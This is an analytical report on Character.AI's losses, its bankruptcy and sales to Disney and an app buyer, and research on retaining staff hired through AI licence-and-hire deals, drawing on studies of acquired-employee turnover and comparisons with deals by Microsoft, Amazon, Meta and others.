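| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
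| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Subscription revenue, best month | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Even after halving its computing costs, Character.AI spent more on computing in an average month of 2026 than it had ever earned in a month. Monthly subscription revenue sometimes fell below $1 million and peaked at $2.8 million, equivalent to about 280,000 people paying $9.99, or about one in 70 of its 20 million users. Across all users, the company earned at most about 27 cents per person a month, while in 2025 it spent about 50 cents per person a month on computing.

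Character.AI was a long way from growing out of such losses, as subscription businesses sometimes do. If its revenue in August 2026 matched its best month, it spent at least $13.3 million that month, and revenue would have had to grow two and a half times, with no rise in costs, to break even. If revenue was lower, it needed to grow even more. More users alone would not have solved the problem, because each would also have needed computing.

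Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News. The figures suggest that the operational problems were the most serious. Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, while revenue was at most $5.3 million, so the company would have lost more than $4 million a month even with no legal bills. Koebler (2026) interprets the company's filings the same way in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The company acknowledged in those filings that its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs, which is fairly convincing because it had every reason to blame lawsuits and regulators instead.

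These numbers also fit how long the money lasted. At a loss of $8–9 million a month, $200 million would last 22 to 25 months, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy 26 months after the deal. Its losses were larger earlier, so it must have had somewhat more than $200 million or have run up debts. It owed more than $50 million when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

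### Disney's licence and its 66 recruits

In 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission. A year later Disney became its most important customer. The two companies signed a services agreement on 18 September 2026 that included terms on exclusivity and advance payment, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). At the beginning of October Anand joined Disney as its first company-wide chief technology officer. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy ten days later, and on 13 October it signed an agreement for Disney to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for some of its legal claims.

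Disney budgeted far more for the staff than for the licence. It planned to spend about $180 million over three years to pay and retain 66 of Character.AI's roughly 86 employees, according to Lang (2026), in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI*. That averages $60 million a year, or about $900,000 a year for each person. EconoTimes' *Disney’s Bid Includes Job Offers for at Least 60 Character.AI Workers* (2026) gives the same $60 million figure for the estimated annual pay in Disney's offers. The money goes to the employees, so none of it helps pay Character.AI's debts.

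Disney set aside $30 million for retention bonuses and will pay part of it one and two years after the deal closes, according to *Character.AI绝大部分员工有望被迪士尼雇佣，前三年总计可获 1.8 亿美元薪酬* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese report based on one from Bloomberg. Yang describes the bonuses as an addition to ordinary pay, but it is not entirely clear whether the $180 million includes them. Character.AI told the court that morale had been extremely low and that its team had been close to leaving en masse. Many employees had already quit because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability".

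Disney was the second large company in just over two years to take a non-exclusive licence from Character.AI and hire its most sought-after people. Most of Google's money had gone to shareholders, but Disney offered the staff nine times as much as it offered the company. By then the shares were probably worth little or nothing, and no venture investors were left to buy out.

Representatives of 41 states also argued in court that the hiring had made the company less attractive to other bidders, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article that draws on a Reuters report. The objection is reasonable, since any other buyer would get the app with only about 20 of its 86 employees. But if the staff really were about to leave, other bidders might have found a company with even fewer people. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, also objected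 to the sale process. The judge let the sale go ahead but did not approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, which the court may consider separately.

### The auction

Character.AI asked to sell its assets under Section 363 of the US bankruptcy code. The buyer in such a sale takes the assets "free and clear" of existing claims as far as the law allows, which makes a company with many lawsuits easier to sell. Disney was the stalking horse for the licence, meaning its offer set the minimum for other bidders. Character.AI looked for separate offers for the app.

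Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the app. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an investment fund, Octave Fund I, registered the company on 13 November, after the bankruptcy had begun and a day before Character.AI named it the stalking horse (the opening bidder). Its first bid was $10 million in cash plus a promise to take over some liabilities, and it raised the cash part to $24.7 million at the auction on 1 December. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, offered $22.5 million plus other consideration and will get the platform if the winner fails to complete the purchase.

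Character.AI valued one winning bid at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That buyer would get the brand, website, apps and AI models, and says it will keep the service running. Disney also won, with a $20 million bid for a licence. According to Faisal, the licence covers code for training and safety but not finished models or users' conversations.

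Most of the remaining dispute was about those conversations. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general argued that the buyer should have to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises and that the court should protect sensitive chats, especially those of minors, from unrestricted transfer or resale, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company answered that it was not selling data to a data buyer. It said that users' chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that the accounts and data of under-18s would not be transferred.

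As of early December 2026, neither sale was final. Judge Brendan Shannon had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.

The two bids total about $52 million, including $44.7 million in cash. The total is 2% of the company's $2.5 billion valuation in the 2024 deal. It is close to the $50 million or more that the company owed, but bankruptcy costs will use up some of the money, and the states' lawsuits could add to the claims. Google's money had already paid off the 2023 investors, so the losses will fall on creditors, people with claims against the company, and employees who had kept shares or options.

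### Did the Google deal cause the failure?

There are good reasons to suspect that the deal led to Character.AI's bankruptcy, though it may not have, since most of what went wrong had begun earlier. Google took the two founders and most of the research team, and within about a year Character.AI was looking for a buyer. Stenlund's account of the bankruptcy includes the loss of the founders, whom Google hired instead of investing in the business. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026), written for NPR's economics programme Planet Money, also connected the bankruptcy with the way Google had "acquired" the startup.

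Character.AI was certainly losing money before its founders left. Its computing costs averaged $13.8 million a month in 2024, or about $166 million for the year, and it had raised only $193 million from investors in total. It had probably been spending more than that average before the August deal, since it gave up training large models afterward. It could not have gone on for long without new money, and its talks about a very large funding round had been stalling for months while Shazeer was still in charge. Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times".

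The problems behind the lawsuits also began under the founders. Garcia's son used the app before the deal, and Shazeer had decided early on to move fast with an entertainment product. The new managers had to deal with the consequences, though they also took more than a year to close open-ended chats to minors. Without the deal, the same families could have sued a poorer company still run by the people they blamed.

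The licence fee, meanwhile, probably kept the company alive. Character.AI would otherwise have needed another rescuer or a drastic reduction in its free service.

The deal did hurt Character.AI when that money began to run out. Koebler argues that OpenAI and Anthropic also have very high costs but have repeatedly raised new cash, while Google and Meta can pay for AI with their advertising revenue. Character.AI could do neither. Investors had backed it largely because of Shazeer, but he was gone and they had taken their profit. The company could no longer offer them a chance to own a leading AI model, only a popular app that lost money on its average user.

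The staff's payout arrangement may have made things worse. Their guaranteed payout ended in July 2026, leaving them with options in a company losing more than $8 million a month. Disney's agreement followed in September and the bankruptcy in October. No source connects these events, and people had already been leaving, but employees had much less reason to stay once the guarantee ended.

The managers who took over in 2024 are partly responsible. In 2025 they spent about $10 million a month on computing, while subscriptions and other income brought in roughly $2.5 million a month in the middle of the year. The company started showing ads about a year after the deal and added in-app purchases later. Charging more people or limiting free use sooner might have made the money last longer, but it could also have driven away users who were used to chatting for hours for free.

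Character.AI would probably have failed or lost its independence without Google, and perhaps sooner. It might have had a better chance if the founders had stayed and found another investor, but they would have needed to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for a business whose costs were several times its income. If Google had bought the whole company, it would have had to support the app or close it, and to answer for the harm that families said it had done. Under the licence, those decisions fell to Character.AI, which had enough money for about two years.

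## Do people who arrive through an acquisition stay, and what holds them?

People who join a company through an acquisition tend to leave sooner than people it hires directly. In one study of 3,700 US startups, about a third of acquired workers had left after a year, compared with an eighth of similar new hires. Share grants and bonuses hold people only while leaving would cost them money, and a rival can make up the loss. No study has separate results for researchers as rich as Shazeer, but they have less reason than most people to stay for pay, and California law gives their employers few other ways to keep them.

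### How long acquired staff stay

In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used quarterly US Census records of employers and earnings to follow 230,000 people who worked at high-tech startups that larger companies bought between 1990 and 2011. New employees often leave, so Kim compared these workers with 1.6 million people the same buyers hired directly in the same year. He matched the two groups by age, sex and previous earnings, and left out anyone in a first job.

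After a year, 34% of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. (The often-quoted figure of 33%, in Somers' *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, comes from an earlier draft of the paper.) The gap then narrowed, probably because most of those who disliked their new employer had left early. Over three years, the acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave.

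Kim's explanation is that acquired workers did not choose their new employer. Founders and investors negotiate the sale, and most staff hear about it afterwards. Someone who joined a startup to avoid bureaucracy may end up working for a large company with slow procedures. To test this, Kim looked at where people who left each company before the deal had gone to work. He counted the two companies as mismatched if a larger share of the acquired company's leavers than of the buyer's had moved to startups. Acquired workers left more often after a mismatched deal. Ordinary hires, who had chosen to move, were almost no more likely to leave when their old and new employers were mismatched in a similar way.

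Another possible explanation is that buyers wanted the technology and dismissed the people. The Census records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, which is a weakness. But Kim counted only people who had worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, and startups with patents did not lose noticeably more staff than those without. Leavers in both groups were also about equally likely to become unemployed, so dismissals probably explain only part of the gap.

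Experience seems to help buyers keep the people they acquire. Among companies that bought several startups, each earlier purchase reduced departures linked to a mismatch by 0.9 percentage points; the average departure rate was about 60%. These companies did not get better at avoiding mismatched startups, so they had apparently learned how to treat people after they arrived. Google has bought dozens of startups, which should have helped it keep the Character.AI group.

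A second study, *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022), combined more than 30 million CVs with a list of all acquisitions of venture-backed companies over two decades. For each acquired employee, it looked for a close match whom the same buyer had hired directly that year. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Toby Stuart, a professor at Berkeley's business school, gave the example of two programmers who each have a computer science degree from a top department and 12 years of experience, so the main difference between them is how they arrived. The acquired employees again left at a much higher rate.

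The consultancy KPMG, which sells advice on retaining staff, found a similar pattern with a simpler method. Its *Talent flight* (2023) examined 19 technology companies with 500 to 2,500 employees whose sale became public in 2020. On average, 32% to 36% of their staff left in each of the two years before the announcement, and 55% to 71% left in each of the two years after. KPMG said layoffs had little effect on these figures. But the sample is small and has no comparison group, so some of the increase may reflect the job market after 2020.

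### Founders and senior scientists

Higher pay normally makes people less likely to leave, but Kim found that among acquired workers, the top quarter of earners were more likely to leave than their lower-paid colleagues. This difference appeared only from the second year. Share grants often pay out nothing until an employee has stayed for a year, so the best-paid people may have waited for the first payment. Ng and Stuart likewise found a larger gap in departures between acquired and directly hired staff among senior people and those with advanced degrees. Departures were most frequent among people in important executive, technical and sales jobs, whom a buyer usually most wants to keep.

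Founders help to negotiate the deal, so Kim left them and the earliest employees out of his main sample, although his results were similar when he included them. The lack of choice he describes doesn't apply to Shazeer, who also knew Google well from his earlier years there, and it applies only partly to the roughly 30 researchers who followed him. In a licence-and-hire deal, employees can refuse the larger company's job offer, whereas a takeover changes their employer automatically. On this reasoning, the Character.AI group should have been easier to keep than the staff of an ordinary acquisition.

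The payout makes founders harder to keep. Stuart thinks acquired employees leave because large companies suit them badly and because the money from their shares means they can afford to. Kim doubts that money explains much of what he found, because he studied employees who weren't founders, and founders get most of the gains from a sale. Wealth is therefore a more plausible explanation when a founder leaves.

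A founder's departure may also affect whether the rest of the team stays. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found that the turnover gap between acquired and ordinary hires was smaller when the startup's founders had stayed together, when the employee had worked at the startup for a long time, and when the buyer ran the startup as a separate unit. This doesn't prove that founders keep their teams from leaving, since founders may stay where things are already going well. If founders do have that effect, the rest of the group had one less reason to stay at Google after Shazeer left. Google had also put him in charge of its main AI project, so it could hardly have kept him in a separate unit.

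In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim (2020) used Census data on the same period and found that acquisitions substantially raised the rate at which employees left to start their own companies, mainly among the most skilled. The effect was stronger when the buyer moved the startup to its own location and mostly disappeared when the startup stayed where it was. Kim suggests that a new owner may not prioritize the employees' ideas, so the employees pursue them elsewhere.

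Biotechnology is a closer comparison for AI scientists, because its companies also depend on knowledge that a few researchers carry in their heads. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) argues that inventors who also work with other companies have more outside opportunities and are more likely to leave after an acquisition. Shazeer's outside opportunities were about as good as anyone's. The paper adds that research often becomes less productive when these inventors leave.

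These findings can't be used to predict how long one very rich researcher will stay. The Census study describes averages across hundreds of thousands of people, does not include their contracts or occupations, and ends more than a decade before the Character.AI deal. Kim also counted people as employed in any year in which they worked for the buyer at all, so Shazeer would count as retained in both 2025 and 2026, although he announced his departure after less than 23 months.

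### What newer data show about AI researchers

Of the people DeepMind hired between 2021 and early 2023, 78% were still there two years later, according to SignalFire's figures in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The rate was 80% at Anthropic, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Shazeer stayed less than two years after his second return to Google, but the comparison is rough because most of DeepMind's recruits were much less sought after than he was, and competition for researchers later became fiercer.

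Keeping people has since become harder for DeepMind. Nolan reported an analysis by the British company Zeki Data, which found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. In the year to August 2026, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

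Those figures combine hiring with departures, so the ratio can fall when a company recruits fewer people, even if no more leave. Comparing percentages can also mislead. Zeki reported a net loss in language models because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them or in related systems, against 15.6% of recruits. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, 100 departures would include about 19 such specialists and the 200 arrivals about 31, so their number would have risen even as their share fell. The AlphaFold2 paper is a better sign of trouble among senior scientists, since 13 of its 29 named authors had left DeepMind.

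Few of these people arrived through acquisitions, and short stays seem common among leading AI researchers however they were hired. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI might develop, reports that the founders of Thinking Machines Lab had each spent about three to four years at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after two to four. It infers that the most important researchers don't stay anywhere for long. That conclusion is too strong, because the examples include only people who left and founded new companies, and exclude researchers who stayed.

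*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by studying moves between companies from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. AI workers increasingly went to a small number of employers. The top tenth of companies received 56% of those who moved in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet the most important companies in this network changed often. In the United States, an average of 73% kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the market for other workers.

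These percentages refer to companies, not employees, and the study does not measure how long anyone stayed after an acquisition. They suggest that a company can attract many AI specialists one year and lose its lead the next. The data end before the bidding for researchers that followed ChatGPT's release, so the turnover may have increased since.

### Why buy a startup to get its people?

Acquired staff leave readily, yet companies still pay for a whole startup instead of just offering its best people jobs. The law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky argued in *Acqui-Hiring* (2013) that the main reason is the founders' reputation with investors. Founders who resign leave their investors with shares in a company that has lost its team, and they may need those investors' money for their next startup. If the buyer pays everyone, the founders can leave on good terms. Google's payment to Character.AI's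 shareholders fits this explanation.

Buying a startup also brings in people who already work well together, which Stuart thinks makes them worth more than the same number of strangers. Outsiders may find it hard to tell who was responsible for a team's success, so hiring all of them is safer than guessing.

Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, argue that a company may buy a startup to shut down its main competitor for specialist workers, so that it can pay them less. This hardly fits Shazeer's case, because Character.AI stayed open and several rich companies still wanted to employ him.

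A theory of talent hoarding fits better. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) describes two rival companies and a startup that competes with neither. The startup's team may suit a company well or badly, and only that company knows which. The first company can buy the startup before its rival gets the chance. It may do so even if the team suits it badly and the purchase loses money, because it would rather take that loss than risk the team going to the rival and suiting the rival very well.

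The first company should buy if the probability that the team suits its rival, λ, is high enough:

λ ≥ (price + profit without a deal − profit with a poorly suited team) / (profit without a deal − profit if the rival gets a well-suited team)

Suppose the first company earns a profit of 100 without a deal. The startup costs 10, and a poorly suited team would add only 6 to the company's profit, so the company would lose 4 on the purchase. If a well-suited rival bought the startup, the first company's profit would fall by 20, to 80. The company should therefore buy if there is at least a 20% chance (4 divided by 20) that the team suits its rival.

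The model doesn't include resignations, but the same reasoning shows that buying a team can be worth it even if the team leaves early. If the team joins the rival halfway through the period, the first company has paid 10 for work worth 3 and suffers half of the damage, another 10, so it loses 17 in total. It would have lost 20 if the rival had hired the team at the start, so buying was worth it if the chance of that was at least 85%. If the team leaves to start an unrelated company instead, the first company loses only 7, and a 35% chance is enough.

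Hoarding probably explains part of what Google paid, but not the whole deal. Benkert and colleagues expect hoarding mainly when one company discovers a little-known team before its rivals, and less when several companies bid at once or the founder can demand a high price. Character.AI was famous, and Shazeer was in a strong position to bargain. Google also gave him an important job, so keeping him from rivals was not its only aim. But even a company that badly needs a researcher may pay extra because its competitors need him too. By the same reasoning, Shazeer's move to OpenAI was about the most damaging way for Google to lose him, because a competitor gained him.

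The theory also predicts unstable jobs for acquired staff, because a company has less reason to keep people it doesn't need once its rivals stop wanting them. The high turnover in the studies is consistent with this, but poor matches and large payouts would also cause it, so the figures can't show how common hoarding is.

### Pay as a reason to stay

Employers usually tie pay to staying through vesting. After an acquisition, employees typically earn their new shares over three or four years. The incentive to stay weakens as the shares vest. An employee with a $40 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose all of it by leaving on the first day, but only $10 million by leaving after three years. Employers therefore have to keep adding new grants.

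A company can also speed up vesting to attract recruits, but this weakens its hold on them later. OpenAI did this for new employees and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. KPMG considers such bonuses the most persuasive short-term incentive and says retention plans after an acquisition usually cover six months to two years. A $1.5 million bonus would add 0.2% to the wealth of someone with $750 million.

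With a clawback, the employee gets the money at once but may have to return it. In principle this gives the same reason to stay as vesting, but the employer has to recover money that the employee may already have spent or paid tax on. A California law, AB 692, bans most contracts signed since January 2026 that make workers repay their employer when they leave. Employers can still recover part of a signing bonus, but only for up to two years and in proportion to the time left. Shazeer returned to Google before the law took effect.

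This example uses invented numbers and leaves out tax, salary and changes in share prices. A researcher has $750 million from the sale of a startup and works for the company that paid it. The company will also give the researcher shares worth $100 million over the next two years. A rival offers $80 million over the same period.

| | Stay for two years | Move to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the startup | $750 million | $750 million |
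| Current employer's unvested shares | $100 million | $0 |
| Rival's pay | $0 | $80 million |
| Total | $850 million | $830 million |

Moving costs the researcher $20 million, or 2.4% of the total. A colleague with the same grant and offer but only $1 million in savings would have $81 million instead of $101 million, a loss of almost 20%. The same unvested shares therefore give the colleague a much stronger financial reason to stay. If the researcher would give up $20 million to do more interesting work, the rival can hire them without matching their current employer's pay. It could also add $20 million to its offer to make up the difference.

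A payment at signing, however large, can't hold someone who keeps it whether they stay or leave. The $750 million may even make leaving easier, since a richer person can afford to give up more pay for a job they prefer.

The result changes if the buyer pays the $750 million over four years. After two years, the researcher would have received $375 million, with another $375 million to come. The researcher would still end up with $850 million by staying, but only $455 million by moving. The rival would have to raise its offer by $395 million to make up the difference.

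Buyers sometimes require founders to stay for a set period to receive part of the sale price, but a founder with other interested buyers can refuse. No such condition is public in Shazeer's case. Even a strict schedule only postpones the problem, because after the last payment the researcher is richer and has no further payment to stay for.

### What an employer can forbid

A non-compete clause bars people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies have used strict non-competes alongside very high pay to keep their researchers. But section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all such clauses, and since 2024 the state has applied the ban to contracts signed elsewhere too. Google, OpenAI and Character.AI all had their headquarters in California, so a researcher there can generally leave one of them and join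 another without a waiting period.

The law makes an exception for owners who sell all their shares in a business, who can promise the buyer not to compete with it. If Google had bought Character.AI, it might have asked Shazeer for such a promise. But Google took a licence instead of buying the business, which would have made the exception hard to use. Even after a purchase, the promise could have covered only Character.AI's kind of business and might not have kept him from research at OpenAI. The deal's structure may therefore have deprived Google of a way to keep him, though probably a weak one.

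British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. For senior staff, the limit is often between six months and a year. Employers can also require long notice periods and may pay people to stay at home during them, which is known as gardening leave. This matters to Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

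Neither measure makes anyone want to stay, but a year is a long time in AI. A researcher who spends it at home joins the rival with older knowledge, and the previous employer has time to release the work. In return, the employer pays a year's salary for no work, and the clause may lead some recruits to turn down the job.

Confidentiality rules apply in California as well. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, and alleges that OpenAI used internal codenames to get secrets out of job applicants, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Such a lawsuit can make a rival more careful about what it asks new employees, but it doesn't stop people from changing jobs.

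### Promises of computing power and freedom

Axios reported that leading researchers care about computing power, influence over what their company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, as well as pay. Some want to earn as much as they can now because they expect AI to take over more of their work. This makes a long vesting schedule less attractive, since they can't be sure rivals will still want them in four years.

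An employer's promise of computing power or independence is harder to keep than a promise of money. A company knows how many shares it has granted, but the value of a thousand chips depends on what its other teams need that month. Its priorities may change, as they seem to have when Google moved computing power away from one of Shazeer's projects.

DeepMind's history shows how hard it is to secure such promises in advance. When Google bought the company in 2014, Hassabis accepted partly because he would get Google's resources without having to build a profitable business first. In an August 2026 commentary on Dean's departure, Huxiu calls this an unwritten contract. Around 2015 the two sides discussed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company and three independent members, but they never created it. Google also stopped a team of about 20 people that Hassabis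 had set up to study high-speed trading. Huxiu concludes that top researchers care more about how much of a company's resources they control than about how much the company owns.

Later changes at DeepMind had a similar effect on people who had not joined through an acquisition. Staff told Nolan that the company had moved from open-ended research towards improving Gemini and making money from it. It also began reviewing papers more strictly and delaying some of those on generative AI by six months. One former engineer said that people who had joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This resembles the mismatch Kim found after acquisitions, except that these people had chosen their employer before it changed.

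More freedom might have kept some of them, but Gemini would probably have developed more slowly if Google had let every senior researcher pursue a separate project. Google merged its two AI groups because separate teams were wasting ideas and computing power. A company can give a few people that freedom, though others will then ask why they don't get the same.

### Backing people who leave

Google responded differently when Jeff Dean left in August 2026 with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to found Discovery Loop (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). Pichai tried several times to keep them, according to unnamed sources in an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026). When that failed, Google became one of the startup's founding investors.

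Discovery Loop aims to build a system that can do research largely by itself. The system would propose a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, analyse the results and use them to plan the next one. The startup is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Google is its cloud provider and will reportedly supply its computing power for the first year. The two companies also plan to work together on machine-learning systems and infrastructure.

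Under this arrangement Google no longer employs the four researchers and can't assign them to Gemini. But it will share in any profit from their work, may learn from it and could earn money from their computing bills after the first year. The founders have a strong reason to stay at Discovery Loop, because the value of their shares depends on its success. They also get to choose their project, which Google could not easily have offered them while they were running Gemini.

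In an extension of their model, Benkert and colleagues find that a stake of this kind in a startup can be a cheaper way to keep its people from a rival than hiring them, but only if it gives the investor some power to block a sale. Otherwise, the rival can still buy the team. The size of Google's stake and the rights attached to it do not appear to be public. Even a right to block a sale would not stop a founder from resigning to join OpenAI.

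Alphabet's shares fell 4% the day the departure was announced, although Hassabis's change of role, announced at the same time, may also have contributed. Huxiu's commentary is more hopeful and suggests that companies ask whether talented people can remain useful partners after they resign. It is too early to know whether Discovery Loop will be such a partner.

Google could probably not have used the same approach with Shazeer in 2026. It can invest in a former employee's new startup, but Shazeer joined an established competitor that was preparing to go public. A stake in OpenAI would not have given Google any say over his work. The approach would have suited his 2021 departure better, because he wanted to build a product that Google was unwilling to release. If Google had owned a large enough stake in Character.AI from the beginning, it would have recovered part of what it later paid the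 shareholders to get him back.

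## How well have similar AI deals kept the people they were made for?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google made four large licence-and-hire deals in 2024, and within two years they had lost two of the four leaders they most wanted: Shazeer and David Luan, whom Amazon hired from Adept. Mustafa Suleyman is still at Microsoft. Pieter Abbeel, who came to Amazon from Covariant, appears to still be there and has risen to lead its main AI model team. Four cases are too few to show whether such deals keep people better or worse than ordinary hiring.

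### The deals so far

The table lists the main deals by date, with the person each buyer seems to have wanted most. Most of the prices come from a June 2026 column by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, *About Those "Hackquisitions"*. The Scale AI deal is a partial exception to the pattern, because Meta bought 49% of the company, which prepares training data.

| Deal | Reported price | Main recruit | Latest known position | Months served | The startup afterwards |
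|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman | At Microsoft, December 2026 | 32 | Kept its products, lost most of its staff |
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | $330 million | David Luan | Left in February 2026 | about 20 | Went on with about 20 employees |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer | Announced his move to OpenAI in June 2026 | 22 | Filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 |
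| Amazon–Covariant, August 2024 | $400 million | Pieter Abbeel | At Amazon, July 2026 | at least 23 | Went on under its former chief operating officer |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | nearly $15 billion | Alexandr Wang | At Meta, November 2026 | 17 | Remained separate, with Meta owning 49% |
| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan | Unclear | up to 17 | Cognition bought the rest |
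| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Jonathan Ross | Unclear | under 12 | Went on under a new chief executive |

Suleyman's position was confirmed most recently, in December, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, described him as the head of Microsoft AI. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) still called Wang chief AI officer on 23 November. In June, Siegler considered the other recent deals too small or, like Groq's, too new to judge.

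### How many stayed

Groq's deal is less than a year old, so it is too recent for a one-year or two-year count. The Scale and Windsurf deals are old enough only for the one-year count.

| Time after the deal | Deals old enough | Leader stayed | Leader left | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 (Windsurf) |
| 24 months | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

This counts Abbeel as having stayed for two years, which is very likely but not certain. He would have completed two years on 30 August 2026, but the latest report that he was still in his job is from 30 July. His team released a new model in December, and there is no sign that he has left.

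On this count, two of the four leaders were still there after two years. SignalFire's two-year retention rates for ordinary hires were higher, including 78% at DeepMind and 64% at Meta, but with so few leaders, the difference could easily be chance. If each leader independently had a 78% chance of staying, the probability that at least two would leave is 21% (1 − 0.78⁴ − 4 × 0.22 × 0.78³). At Meta's rate, it is 45%. Two out of four is consistent with a wide range of true retention rates, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93%.

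The result looks worse when measured by money than by number of deals. The four deals of 2024 cost about $4.1 billion together, and about 74% of that went on the two whose leaders left, most of it in Google's fee. That fee works out at $120 million for each month Shazeer stayed, compared with between $16 million and $20 million a month for the leaders in the other three deals. These monthly figures ignore everyone else the buyers hired, and those for Suleyman and Abbeel will keep falling as long as they stay.

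The retention rate also depends on who is counted. The buyers hired 12 founders in the four deals of 2024: two from Inflection, five from Adept, two from Character.AI and three from Covariant. At least five of them left within two years, so at most 58% stayed. The choice of Abbeel as Covariant's main recruit is also debatable. Peter Chen was the startup's chief executive, and Abbeel stands out partly because Amazon later promoted him. It is unclear whether Chen is still at Amazon. If he has left, listing him instead of Abbeel would mean that only one leader in four stayed.

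News coverage can make retention look worse or better than it is. Famous researchers make headlines when they leave, but reporters rarely write about those who stay, so readers may think everyone leaves. Less famous people can leave almost unnoticed. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, had to look through LinkedIn profiles to establish how many of Adept's founders had gone.

### The leader who left Amazon

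Adept was developing agents that operate ordinary software on a user's behalf. Luan had run research and engineering at OpenAI for three years and led Google's work on large language models before he founded Adept in 2022. In June 2024 he joined Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) group, led by Rohit Prasad, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). Four other founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot, came with him, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Top Execs from AGI Startup Adept* (2024). Amazon hired about two thirds of Adept's staff, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, so it got a far more complete team than Google got from Character.AI.

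The founders soon began to leave. Elsen left after four months and is now at the data company Databricks. Odena and Nye left for Meta after about a year. Luan stayed to run the AGI Lab, a small research group in San Francisco that Amazon formally set up in December 2024. Its main product was Nova Act, a model and tools for building agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Amazon presented it in March 2025 and made it generally available that December. Luan said its customers included the car-rental company Hertz.

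Prasad left at the end of 2025, and Peter DeSantis, who had been at Amazon for 27 years, took over the wider organisation. Luan announced his own departure in February 2026 and left that week. He wrote that there were "opportunities for me to take on more areas" at Amazon, but that he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new abilities. This resembles the best guess about why Shazeer left. The departure of Prasad, who had hired him, may also have played a part, though Luan did not mention it.

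In July 2026 Amazon closed the AGI Lab and cut jobs in the division, according to *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*, an article in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus. The company said it was concentrating on the work most valuable to customers. When Luan left, Szot was still at Amazon, and so was Bryan Silverthorn, another recruit from Adept, who was leading research on training agent models. It is unclear whether they kept their jobs after the July cuts. Amazon still maintains Nova Act, a working product from the deal, but it has lost the lab's leader and most of the founders.

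### The roboticist who took over Amazon's language models

Amazon's other 2024 deal, with Covariant, turned out quite differently. Covariant made AI for warehouse robots. Amazon hired three of its founders, Chen, Abbeel and Rocky Duan, and about a quarter of its staff, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires Covariant founders, inks licensing deal with robotics AI startup*. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's models, including one that lets robots follow text or image instructions. Covariant maintained a few hundred robots and Amazon had more than 750,000, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, so Amazon had an obvious use for the technology.

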